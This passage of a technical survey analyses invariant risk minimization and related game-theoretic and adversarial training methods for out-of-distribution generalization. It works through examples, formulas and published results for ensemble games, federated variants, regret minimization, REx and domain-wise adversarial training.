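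The game reduced bias here to about the level that ordinary training reached for DistilBERT with balanced data, which was 0.308. Most of this reduction does not depend on the competition, since averaged heads achieved nearly the same reduction. Both methods sample the two environments equally often, whatever their sizes, which already corrects much of the imbalance. A good deal of bias remains, since a value of 0.31 corresponds to a constant preference of roughly 81 to 19 for one word.

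In the third experiment, Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 domains of the Pile, a large collection of texts that includes patents, subtitles and scientific papers, and tested on other domains. With DistilBERT, the game lowered perplexity from 31.5 to 30.3 on the new domains and from 26.0 to 20.3 on new text from the training domains. The gain was larger on familiar kinds of text, which one would not expect if the game's main effect were to discard unstable correlations. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose only from 72.1 to 72.5. Across all the experiments, Peyrard and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.63 that the game would beat averaged heads under the same settings, with an uncertainty of 0.10.

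### Federated learning

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals or phones, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) treats each client as both an environment and a player. Each client trains a classifier on its own data, while the server coordinates the training and updates the representation. The clients still have to exchange their classifiers, because each one needs the others' to compute the average.

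The original algorithm is poorly suited to this setting because clients must take turns updating, and every turn requires communication. Gupta and colleagues made three changes. All clients update at the same time. Each client responds to the others' past classifiers as well as their current ones, which dampens the oscillations. The representation is updated using the gradient over all the data instead of a mini-batch, so fewer rounds are needed.

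They tested these changes on Colored MNIST, Colored Fashion MNIST and Spurious CIFAR10, which contains photographs of vehicles and animals with a black patch whose position is the spurious feature. The table gives test accuracy in per cent over five runs. FedAvg, the usual federated method, averages the clients' models and corresponds to ERM.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 |
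|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 12.5 ± 4.3 | 13.3 ± 2.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| F-IRM, clients in turn | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 68.4 ± 1.8 | 47.4 ± 4.3 |
| V-IRM, clients in turn | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 1.3 | 46.1 ± 6.0 |
| F-IRM, parallel | 67.1 ± 3.0 | 69.7 ± 2.1 | 52.1 ± 1.6 |
| V-IRM, parallel | 68.3 ± 5.2 | 69.9 ± 3.4 | 50.4 ± 3.0 |
| F-IRM, parallel with memory | 67.2 ± 3.0 | 71.4 ± 4.2 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| V-IRM, all three changes | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 69.4 ± 5.5 | 49.9 ± 5.7 |

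Parallel updates reduced communication without lowering accuracy. As the number of clients increased from two to ten, the number of rounds needed rose sharply for the sequential version of F-IRM but not for the parallel version. Most differences between the variants are within the variation between runs. On Spurious CIFAR10, none of the variants did better than always answering "animal", which would score about 53%.

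The sequential methods in this table are federated versions of those Ahuja and colleagues tested. On Colored MNIST, V-IRM scored 63.8% in this table but 49.1% in Ahuja and colleagues' tests. Such a large difference for the same game on the same data suggests that the result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which Gupta and colleagues made ten times smaller for the representation.

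The memory also changes the game, because the published formula adds the average of each opponent's past classifiers to its current one but still divides the total by $n$. When there are two clients and their classifiers have stopped changing, the first client responds to $(w^1+2w^2)/2$ and the second to $(2w^1+w^2)/2$, while the model predicts with $(w^1+w^2)/2$, so the equivalence theorem no longer applies. In Example 1 with $X_2$ as the representation, the original game has no equilibrium, but this one has an equilibrium with an average multiplier of 0.64, which is optimal in neither environment. With $X_1$, the average multiplier is 2/3 instead of 1. This shrinks all the scores, which distorts the predicted probabilities but leaves the chosen class unchanged, so an accuracy test would not detect it.

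## Training against an explicit adversary

Min-max training adds an opponent that measures how far the model is from invariance. The opponent trains a separate classifier for each environment on the model's features, and the training objective penalises the model for any improvement over its shared classifier. In the ensemble game, no player tries to expose a flaw in the model. If the representation contains a spurious feature, the game may have no equilibrium, which does not indicate how far the model is from invariance.

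### The opponent's gain

In environment $e$, the opponent's gain is the risk of the shared classifier minus the lowest risk that any classifier can reach on the same features:

$$G^e(w,\Phi) = R^e(w\circ\Phi) - \min_{w_e} R^e(w_e\circ\Phi).$$

Training adds the gains to the ordinary risk, with a penalty weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\max_{w_1,\dots,w_n}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\sum_e\left[R^e(w\circ\Phi) - R^e(w_e\circ\Phi)\right].$$

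The opponent maximises the same quantity that the model minimises, so this game is zero-sum, unlike the ensemble game. Lin and colleagues used the same bracketed expression in their method for data without environment labels, where the opponent also chose the environments.

The gain cannot be negative, because the opponent can always copy $w$. It is zero in an environment exactly when no other classifier on $\Phi$ has a lower risk there, so it is zero in every environment exactly when $w\circ\Phi$ is an invariant predictor. This equivalence holds only if the opponent chooses from the same class of classifiers as the model and finds the best one. A poorly trained opponent can miss a violation of invariance, and one with a richer class can find a gain even against an invariant predictor.

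In Example 1, take $\Phi = X_2$ and $w = 20/21$. This classifier is optimal at $\sigma^2=10$, so the opponent gains nothing there. At $\sigma^2=20$ the best multiplier is $40/41$ and the mean square of $X_2$ is 41, so the gain is

$$41\left(\tfrac{40}{41}-\tfrac{20}{21}\right)^2 \approx 0.022.$$

This predictor has a total risk of about 2. The causal rule $\hat Y = X_1$ has a total risk of 30, but the opponent gains nothing against it. The causal rule therefore scores better only if $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 1,270.

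A better choice of $w$ raises this threshold. For a fixed representation, the opponent's lowest risks do not depend on $w$, so the best shared classifier is the ERM classifier for any $\lambda$. The penalty can affect the result only through the representation. The table gives the ERM classifier for each set of features, with totals over the two environments.

| Features | Shared classifier | Total risk | Total gain | $\lambda$ needed for the causal rule to score better |
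|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 30 | 0 | – |
| $X_2$ | 0.968 | 1.94 | 0.0075 | 3,750 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.0625 and 0.9375 | 1.88 | 0.0135 | 2,080 |

IRMv1 needs a weight of only about 8.5 to reject $\tfrac{20}{21}X_2$, but the two weights are in different units. For a single feature under squared loss, the gain equals IRMv1's squared gradient divided by four times the mean square of the prediction. This division makes the gain independent of the scale of the features, so the classifier does not have to be fixed at 1.

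Even a very large weight $\lambda$ does not recover the causal rule exactly, because a single feature can mix $X_1$ with a little $X_2$. At $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, the best such mixture predicts about $0.98X_1 + 0.10X_2$.

The gain also has the discontinuity that led Arjovsky and colleagues to reject similar penalties, so it doesn't lead gradient descent to shrink a spurious feature gradually. One way to avoid this problem is to have the model either keep or drop each input.

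### Choosing words as evidence

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that selects a few words from a review, called the rationale, and predicts a rating from those words alone. A review that praises a beer's smell usually praises its taste as well, so a model trained only for accuracy may pick the wrong sentence as evidence.

The method uses three networks. A generator selects the words $Z$, one predictor estimates the label $Y$ from $Z$, and an opposing predictor receives both $Z$ and the environment label $E$. If $L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without the environment label and $L_e$ the loss of the one with it, the objective is

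$$\min_{g,f_i}\;\max_{f_e}\; L_i(g,f_i) + \lambda\,h\big(L_i(g,f_i)-L_e(g,f_e)\big),$$

where $g$ is the generator, $f_i$ and $f_e$ are the predictors, and $h$ is an increasing convex function, such as $h(t)=t$. A single predictor that sees the environment label replaces the separate classifiers.

With cross-entropy loss and sufficiently flexible predictors, the lowest values of the two losses are the conditional entropies $H(Y\mid Z)$ and $H(Y\mid Z,E)$. Their difference is the information the environment adds about the label once the selected words are known. It is zero exactly when the label is independent of the environment given those words. For binary labels, this is the IRM condition.

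Chang and colleagues illustrate this with binary variables. A cause $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, and an effect $X_2$ is a copy of the label with 10% of its values flipped. $X_1$ equals 1 in 50% of cases in one environment and 60% in the other. This shift makes the label 1 more common, so the probability of label 1 given $X_2=1$ rises from 0.9 to about 0.926, while the probability given $X_1=1$ stays at 0.9. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the opponent gains only about 0.0017 bits per example from $X_2$, compared with a loss of 0.47 bits. Yet a penalty weight of about 1 is enough to favour $X_1$, because $X_2$ is only slightly more accurate. In Example 1 the weight had to be in the thousands because the spurious feature reduced the error so much.

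In the first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to movie reviews. The mark matched the sentiment 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the test data. A standard rationale model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and predicted the sentiment with 72% accuracy. The invariant model never selected it and reached 87% accuracy.

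The second experiment used real beer reviews and compared the selected words with human annotations. The invariant model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 53 for the appearance rating with 20-word rationales, compared with 12 and 14 for two earlier methods. All three had validation accuracies between 78% and 83%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed which models chose the wrong evidence. The invariant model's advantage was smaller for aroma, and disappeared when the aroma rationales were ten words long.

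However, Chang and colleagues split the beer reviews into environments in an unusual way, by how well the other ratings predicted the target rating, so the split depended partly on the label. Such splits can make the right features look unstable, and the theory does not guarantee the good result on this dataset.

### Competing with a classifier that has not seen the environment

In chemistry, the natural environments are often too small for this approach. Chemists group molecules by scaffold, the core that remains after removing the side chains. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) describes a toxicity dataset with 1,600 scaffolds, 75% of which occur in only one molecule. An opponent with a single molecule in its environment can fit the label exactly, so its gain doesn't measure invariance.

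Larger groups of scaffolds do not solve the problem entirely, because the scaffold is part of the molecule, so the input reveals the environment. Jin and colleagues prove that any representation that keeps all the information about the label then satisfies IRM. Knowing the environment does not improve the opponent's predictions, since the features already contain everything the environment could reveal about the label.

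Their remedy is to hold out each environment in turn. They define its regret as

$$R^e(w_{-e}\circ\Phi) - R^e(w_e\circ\Phi),$$

where $w_{-e}$ is the best classifier for all the other environments combined and $w_e$ is the best for $e$. Training minimises the ordinary risk plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the regrets. In Example 1 with $\Phi=X_2$, the two regrets are 0.011 and 0.022, a total of 0.033, compared with a total gain of 0.0075. The regret is larger because a classifier that has never seen an environment cannot compromise with it. For one feature, two environments and squared loss, it is always at least four times the smallest total gain. The causal rule then beats $X_2$ at a weight of about 840 instead of 3,750.

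Regret can also detect a problem when the input reveals the environment. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the label depends only on whether $X_2$ is positive, and the environments differ only in the range of $X_1$. If the representation keeps both variables, one classifier is perfect in both environments and the opponent gains nothing. But a slightly tilted boundary can also be perfect in the first environment and fail in the second. The regret is positive if training on the first environment produces such a boundary, so the penalty depends on which of several equally good classifiers the optimiser finds.

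Training adjusts each classifier $w_e$ to lower its own loss and the representation to raise that loss. Jin and colleagues train both at once using a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass.

Training can account for individual scaffolds without making each one an environment. An additional network learns to recognise a molecule's scaffold from its features, and training then shifts the features in the direction that makes the scaffold harder to recognise. An extra regret term compares the classifier $w_{-e}$, trained on the unshifted features, with one trained on the shifted features.

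Jin and colleagues tested both versions on QM9, a dataset of quantum-chemical properties, training on molecules with at most seven atoms and testing on molecules with nine. For heat capacity, the mean absolute error was 5.34 with ERM, 5.33 with IRM, 4.86 with regret minimisation and 3.91 with the scaffold version. Averaged over all 12 properties, the scaffold version had an error of 41.7, against 52.3 for the best competing method. This average mixes different units, though, and one property with large values accounts for more than half of the difference. The scaffold version was no better than the competing methods on four of the properties.

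On three drug-related classification datasets, basic regret minimisation performed about as well as the other methods. The scaffold version did better, most clearly on HIV activity. Both versions gave small improvements on two protein tasks. For example, accuracy at recognising distantly related proteins rose from 22.3% to 23.8%.

### Selecting variables, with a statistical guarantee

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, supply what the other adversarial methods lack, a proof of how accurate the result is with a finite amount of data. Their predictor $g$ uses some subset $S$ of the input variables, and the opponent chooses a function $f^e$ for each environment:

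$$\min_g\;\max_{f^e}\;\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(Y,g(X))] + \gamma\sum_e\mathbb{E}_e\left[(Y-g(X))f^e(X)-\tfrac12 f^e(X)^2\right].$$

The opponent looks for a pattern in the model's errors, which is another way of looking for a better predictor. If $h = g+f^e$ is the rival prediction, the expression in square brackets is

$$\tfrac12\left[(Y-g)^2-(Y-h)^2\right],$$

so under squared loss its maximum is exactly half the opponent's gain. The best rival is the average of $Y$ given the variables in $S$, computed separately in each environment.

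The opponent may use only the variables that $g$ uses. For the causal rule in Example 1, the only such variable is $X_1$, and the opponent gains nothing. If the opponent could use $X_2$, it would gain 9.1 in one environment and 19.0 in the other, so the causal rule would incur a penalty.

In the setting of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a representation can keep only the stable sum of two unstable features. Selecting variables also prevents this, because the opponent receives both features separately and can weight them differently in each environment. This is partly why two environments can be enough here, even with many inputs.

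The guarantee requires an identification condition. Let $S^*$ be the true set of variables and $m^*$ the invariant prediction based on it. If adding a set of variables $S$ to $S^*$ would bias the pooled regression away from $m^*$, then the average of $Y$ given the variables in $S$ must differ between at least two environments. Example 1 satisfies this condition with its two environments, because the regressions on $X_2$ alone and on both features change with $\sigma^2$.

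The penalty weight must also be large enough. Gu and colleagues define the threshold

$$\gamma^* = \max_S \frac{b(S)}{d(S)},$$

where $b(S)$ is the squared bias from adding $S$ to the true variables, $d(S)$ is the variation between environments of the prediction from $S$, and the maximum covers all sets with positive bias. Their theorem applies when $\gamma\ge 8\gamma^*$. With enough data, the method then keeps every variable in $S^*$ and drops those that would bias the prediction. The worst case is a spurious variable that causes a large bias but whose relation to the label hardly changes.

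In the linear version of Example 1, the bias is about 14.1 and the variation for $X_2$ is 0.0037, so $\gamma^*$ is about 3,750 and the guarantee would require a $\gamma$ of at least about 30,000. The theorem also requires bounded inputs, but Gaussian variables are unbounded. Gu and colleagues suggest a value such as 36 for finding causes. With that value in Example 1, the ERM regression on both features would have a total score of about 2.1, compared with 30 for the causal rule, so the method would select the wrong variables however much data it had. A very large $\gamma$ is harmless in large samples, but the error bound for small samples grows in proportion to $\gamma$.

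Once the sample is large enough, the error shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, as in a regression where the right variables are already known. That rate is $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$ for $n$ examples per environment, where $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the hardest component of $m^*$ divided by its number of inputs. For a component with three inputs and bounded second derivatives, $\alpha = 2/3$ and the rate is $n^{-2/7}$, so ten times as much data roughly halves the error. The rate holds even if the spurious relations are much more complicated than $m^*$.

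Gu and colleagues also show that when the data come from a structural equation model without hidden common causes, and the equation and noise for $Y$ never change, the method finds a set of variables they call the "pragmatic direct causes". This set closely resembles the stable blanket of Kühne and colleagues, so it can include some effects of $Y$ as well as its direct causes. For the method to find only the direct causes, the environments generally have to include interventions on every direct effect of $Y$ that is not downstream of another direct effect.

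Searching all subsets would take too long, so the method gives each variable a random gate with a value between 0 and 1. The gates are smooth enough for gradient descent, and training gradually pushes them towards fully open or fully closed. The theorem describes the exact solution of the min-max problem but does not prove that this procedure finds it. The method also needs each input variable to be meaningful on its own, which rules out raw pixels.

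### Adversaries that choose weights

An adversary does not have to train a classifier. In risk extrapolation, or REx, it chooses how much each training environment counts. Ordinary robust optimisation allows only non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it considers only mixtures of the training environments. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, also allow negative weights, down to some limit $-\beta$. With two environments, the worst case becomes

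$$(1+\beta)\max(R^1,R^2)-\beta\min(R^1,R^2).$$

Risk extrapolation (REx) is based on the idea that future changes will resemble the differences between the training environments but may be larger. Making $\beta$ large pushes the two risks towards equality, and a simpler version penalises the variance of the risks directly. Krueger and colleagues prove that versions of REx can recover causal mechanisms, and report that it outperforms IRM when the input distribution and the spurious relations change together.

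Example 1 shows why equal risks can be the wrong goal. The risk of a linear rule is a linear function of $\sigma^2$, so extrapolating by $\beta$ is the same as training at $\sigma^2 = 20+10\beta$. With $\beta=10$, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.992, even higher than under ERM. As $\beta$ grows, the solution approaches $\hat Y = X_2$, which has a risk of 1 in both environments because its only error is the measurement noise in $X_2$. The causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, and REx penalises the difference.

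REx finds the causal rule if the noise in $Y$ has the same variance in every environment. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 in both environments, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. With $\beta=10$ the weight on $X_2$ falls to 0.23, and it approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. The opponent's gain works whether or not the noise in $Y$ varies between environments, because it subtracts the lowest risk attainable in each one, which removes the effect of noise that no classifier could predict.

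In Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, the adversary controls the penalty weight itself. Their method, OOD-TV-IRM, solves

$$\min_\Phi\;\max_\Psi\; R(\Phi)+\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,P(\Phi),$$

where $P$ is an invariance penalty and $\lambda$ is the output of a second network with parameters $\Psi$, which takes the parameters of the model as its input. One version uses IRMv1's squared gradient for $P$, and another squares the average absolute gradient, which relates to a quantity called total variation. Training alternates between a primal step, which changes $\Phi$ to lower the whole expression, and a dual step, which changes $\Psi$ to raise it.

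Since $P$ is never negative, the dual step can only strengthen the penalty. Unlike a rival classifier, the adversary does not target a particular weakness in the predictor. If $\lambda$ had no upper limit, the penalty for any violation would grow without bound, and the penalty would again act as a strict constraint. Wang and colleagues assume that the parameters are bounded, so $\lambda$ has a maximum. If that maximum did not depend on $\Phi$, solving the problem exactly would be the same as training with $\lambda$ fixed at its maximum.

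Every exact solution is provably a "semi-Nash equilibrium", meaning that the adversary's choice is the best response to the model, and the model's choice is best when the adversary responds optimally to each alternative. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, which requires the model's choice to be best against the adversary's current choice.

The convergence theorem assumes that each player moves at most $1/k^p$ at step $k$, with $p>1$, whatever the size of the gradient. The total length of the steps is then finite, so the parameters must converge. With $p=2$, no player can move further than about 1.64 from its starting point. Choosing $p=1.1$ extends this range to about 10.6, but the theorem's bound for coming within 0.001 of the limit rises from about 1,000 steps to about $10^{40}$. The proof uses only the lengths of the steps, so it would hold even if every step went in a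 random direction. It therefore shows that the parameters converge, but not that they converge to an equilibrium.

The experiments were more encouraging. With known environments and IRMv1's penalty, the learned weight raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 85.6% to 88.3% on simulated data, and from 74.1% to 75.5% on detecting smiles in photographs. Gains of this size are close to the variation between runs, but they occurred on every dataset tested. Without environment labels, Wang and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on the smile task from 60.3% to 69.0% by adding the learned weight to Lin and colleagues' method. Lin and colleagues had reported 67.3% for their method with seven annotated attributes, so much of that improvement may come from a weak baseline.

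### Adversaries that guess the environment or alter the input

Domain-adversarial networks also train a representation against a second network, which learns to predict the environment from the features. The representation is trained to make that prediction impossible, which makes the features $Z$ independent of the environment. IRM instead makes the label independent of the environment given $Z$. Jin and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict when label proportions differ between environments.

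In Example 1, the best possible guess of the environment from $X_1$ is right about 58% of the time, since large values are more common when $\sigma^2=20$, and the best guess from $X_2$ is equally accurate. A domain-adversarial network therefore gives no basis for preferring the cause to the effect. The opponent's gain does distinguish them, because it is zero for $X_1$ and positive for $X_2$.

Adversarial training, in the usual sense of the term, protects a model against small changes to its input, such as altered pixels that a person would not notice. The adversary chooses a change $\delta_x$ for each example to raise the loss, within a limit $\lVert\delta_x\rVert\le\varepsilon$, and the model trains on the altered examples. No environments are involved. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,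 link this procedure to IRM by comparing penalties. For small $\varepsilon$, adversarial training approximately adds

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$$

to the ordinary risk, so it penalises gradients with respect to each input. IRMv1 instead penalises the gradient of an environment's average loss with respect to the classifier.

Xin and colleagues propose domain-wise adversarial training (DAT) to bring the two closer. In DAT, all examples from an environment receive the same change $\delta_e$, and the approximate penalty becomes $\varepsilon\lVert\mathbb{E}_e\nabla_x\ell\rVert$, with the average inside the norm. They prove that IRMv1's penalty is the square of a reweighted version of this quantity, in which each example's gradient is multiplied by its input and bias terms are added. The two penalties become nearly the same, apart from a constant factor and the bias terms,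 if every environment contains a single example and the change is proportional to the input. In that case, however, the environments provide no information about which relations are stable.

The reweighting matters a great deal in Example 1. All the variables have mean zero, so a shared shift $\delta$ adds $(a_1\delta_1+a_2\delta_2)^2$ to the squared error $R^e$ of a linear rule $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$. In the worst case, this increase is $\varepsilon^2(a_1^2+a_2^2)$ in both environments. DAT then amounts to ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but does not remove $X_2$.

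DAT is better suited to images. Xin and colleagues argue that photographs from one environment often share a background, such as grass, which a common change can alter without affecting the varied shapes of the objects. Their comparison includes several of the adversaries described here, and the table gives test accuracy in per cent. The Colored MNIST accuracies are averaged over three choices of test environment. NICO contains objects in different contexts, PACS pictures in different styles, and Terra Incognita wildlife photographs from different locations.

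| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| REx, variance version | 56.3 | 71.5 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Domain-adversarial network | 58.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial training, one change per example | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial training, one change for all data | 58.7 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
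| DAT, one change per environment | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

On Colored MNIST, using a separate perturbation for each environment raised accuracy by about ten points over the other forms of adversarial training, almost to the level of IRM. On the three more realistic datasets, DAT was at most half a point better than ERM. In another test with randomly swapped backgrounds, which should suit the method particularly well, accuracy rose only from 71.9% to 72.6%.

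## Why the game may never settle

Best response dynamics settles only at an equilibrium, so if a game has none, the players keep changing their classifiers throughout training. Something like this happened in the image experiments with the ensemble game, and a later theorem about linear regression explains why.

### The swings in accuracy

In Ahuja and colleagues' experiment on Colored Fashion MNIST, F-IRM's training accuracy rose at first and then swung between about 88% and 75%. The ensemble's output was strongly correlated with colour when accuracy was at 88%, and the correlation was close to zero at 75%. The two environments' classifiers had opposite correlations with colour, positive for the second environment and negative for the first.

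Colour is misleading in 20% of cases in the first environment and 10% in the second. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to either classifier's scores is $\bar{y}-p$, where $\bar{y}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other, and $p$ contains the ensemble's probabilities. Training in each environment therefore adjusts that environment's classifier to reduce the ensemble's errors there.

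Suppose the ensemble uses only colour and gives the label that matches it a probability of 0.9. The error is 0.1 when the colour is right and 0.9 when it is misleading. In the second environment the two kinds of case balance, since $0.9\times0.1 = 0.1\times0.9$. In the first, the misleading cases contribute $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ and the cases where colour is right only $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, so training moves the first environment's classifier against the colour. The ensemble then relies on colour too little for the second environment, so training moves that environment's classifier the other way on its next turn.

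The swings are weak early in training. The ensemble then still misclassifies many images whose colour predicts the correct label, so the second environment has the stronger influence. As those errors disappear, its influence weakens, while the first environment's classifier keeps adding weight against the colour.

This explains why the game doesn't settle, but not why the swings are so large. If each environment made a full best response, an ensemble that used only colour would move between confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 and assign the same labels at both. The first environment's own best classifier also relies on colour. Ordinary training on that environment alone gave 33% test accuracy, and training on the second alone gave 13%. The drop to almost no correlation with colour probably comes from gradient updates that overshoot the best response. The plots used five gradient steps per turn to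 make the swings easier to see, while the runs behind the published accuracies used one.

### What the stopping rule takes for granted

Ahuja and colleagues used the oscillation by stopping training in the low-accuracy state. They trained for at least one pass through the data so that the oscillation was stable, then stopped as soon as training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose from the accuracy plot. Longer training would not have removed the need for this rule, because the oscillation persisted when they trained V-IRM on Colored Desprites for many more steps.

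The rule uses no test data, but it assumes that the less accurate state is the better one. This assumption holds on these datasets because the designers made colour more predictive than shape in training. It would fail in the second world that Lin and colleagues constructed, where the invariant feature is the better predictor in training, so low accuracy would be a sign that the model had lost that feature.

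A threshold also sets no lower limit on training accuracy. An ensemble that ignores colour should score about 75%, but one that uses colour backwards scores less and still passes the test. This may be why F-IRM stopped at a training accuracy of 51.5% on Structured Noise Fashion MNIST. The rule may also explain part of the small spread between runs, since it stops every run at a similar point on the curve.

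### No equilibrium on the raw features

In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues proved that a simple version of the game can lack an equilibrium. Two environments play on the raw features, as in F-IRM, with linear classifiers $w_1$ and $w_2$ and squared loss. The prediction uses the sum of the classifiers instead of their average, which changes only the scale. Let $\Sigma_e$ be the covariance matrix of the features in environment $e$, and $\rho_e$ the vector of their covariances with the label. No feature is redundant, so each environment has a single least-squares solution $w_e^* = \Sigma_e^{-1}\rho_e$.

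At an equilibrium, neither environment can lower its risk, so both gradients are zero:

$$\Sigma_1(w_1+w_2)=\rho_1, \qquad \Sigma_2(w_1+w_2)=\rho_2.$$

The sum $w_1+w_2$ must then equal both $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$, so no equilibrium exists if these solutions differ. If they are equal, every pair of classifiers with that sum is an equilibrium. With more than two environments, no equilibrium exists if any two of the solutions differ.

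This seriously limits the fixed-representation method. The solutions agree when no input is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, so that only the distribution of the inputs changes. ERM also finds the right rule in that case, so in linear regression F-IRM typically has an equilibrium when ERM would suffice, but not in problems such as Example 1.

V-IRM could avoid the difficulty by learning to discard the unstable feature. But its representation update only lowers the total risk, which in Example 1 favours keeping $X_2$. The update does not favour representations that have an equilibrium.

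Randomising does not help in regression either. In the original paper on the game, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a mixed equilibrium, in which each environment draws its classifier from a probability distribution, exists whenever the parameters are bounded and the loss varies continuously with them. But under squared loss, the best reply to a random opponent is a single fixed set of weights that depends only on the opponent's average weights, so every mixed equilibrium of the regression game is an ordinary one with no randomising.

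### One feature, two optima

The players can fail to settle even in a game with a single feature. Suppose the best weight is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Both players start at zero, and each in turn chooses its own weight so that the sum of the two equals the best weight for its environment. Player 1 chooses 0.9, and player 2 responds with −0.3. Player 1 then moves to 1.2, and player 2 moves to −0.6. Each further turn moves one weight another 0.3 away from zero, without bound, while the sum alternates between 0.9 and 0.6.

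Now suppose no weight may exceed 2 in absolute value. The table compares the two games.

| Turn | Uncapped weights | Sum | Weights capped at 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 and −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 and −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 and −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 and −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 and −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 and −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 and −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 and −1.2 | 0.6 |
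| 9 | 2.1 and −1.2 | 0.9 | 2 and −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 and −1.5 | 0.6 | 2 and −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 2.4 and −1.5 | 0.9 | 2 and −1.4 | 0.6 |

The player with the larger optimum reaches the cap first, and the other then adjusts until the sum equals its own optimum, 0.6. If the optima are 0.9 and −0.6, player 1 ends at 2 and player 2 at −2, so the feature's total weight is zero.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to each feature separately when the features whose best weights differ between environments are uncorrelated with all the others. The equilibrium weight is zero if the two optima have opposite signs, and otherwise it is the optimum closer to zero. The game therefore shrinks the weight on a spurious feature whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both environments, but does not remove it. If the optima are 0.9 and 0.6 and the feature has the same variance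 in both environments, ERM gives it a weight of 0.75 and the capped game gives it 0.6, an improvement of only 0.15.

Extra environments do not necessarily help. With an odd number of them, the equilibrium weight is the median of the environments' optima. If two environments have optima of 0.9 and −0.6, the feature's weight is zero, but adding a third with an optimum of 0.7 raises the weight to 0.7. Under the exact IRM constraint, a single differing optimum would be enough to reject this feature.

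### What the capped game guarantees

The convergence theorem in *Linear Regression Games* covers full best responses by two environments. It makes three assumptions:

1. The features have mean zero and none is redundant.
2. Each environment's least-squares solution lies within the cap.
3. Any feature whose best weight differs between environments is uncorrelated with every other feature.

The players then reach the equilibrium from any starting point. If $w^{\sup}$ is the cap and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero difference between the two optima for any feature, the number of turns is at most

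$$\frac{2w^{\sup}}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

In the example the bound is $2\times2/0.3\approx13$, and the weights stop changing after ten. A difference of 0.01 would raise the bound to 400, so the features that are hardest to recognise as unstable also take longest to settle. Fixed-length steps in the direction of the gradient's sign also work, but the sum keeps oscillating within about one step of the equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues show that for correlated features, a different algorithm, based on mirror descent, converges if the features' covariance matrix is the same in both environments.

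The capped game's solution is closer to the causal rule than ERM's when a hidden common cause links the spurious features to the label, none of these features is an effect of the label, and the links leave them uncorrelated. Apart from exceptional cases, this holds for any proportions of data from the two environments. If every spurious correlation changes sign between them, the game recovers the causal rule exactly. Two environments are enough for this, whereas the linear guarantee for IRM requires more as the number of inputs grows.

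Example 1 is outside this theory because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and is correlated with $X_1$, but the capped game still has an equilibrium. With a cap of 2, the equilibrium is the first environment's regression, which puts weights of 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$. ERM puts 0.94 on $X_2$. In the environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and a reversed effect, the equilibrium's error is about 70, slightly below ERM's 74 but far above the causal rule's 10.

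The published experiment with two features was much more favourable. One feature causes the label $Y$ and the other is an effect of it. The noise in $Y$ has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The error is the squared distance from the causal weights, which are 1 and 0.

| Method | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Capped game, limit 2 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Capped game, limit 5 | 0.95 and 0.04 | 0.005 |
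| Uncapped game | 0.34 and 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Game with a penalty on the largest weight | 0.33 and 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Game with an ℓ₂ penalty on the weights | 0.33 and 0.63 | 0.83 |
| ERM | 0.34 and 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63 and 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 0 and 0 | 1.0 |

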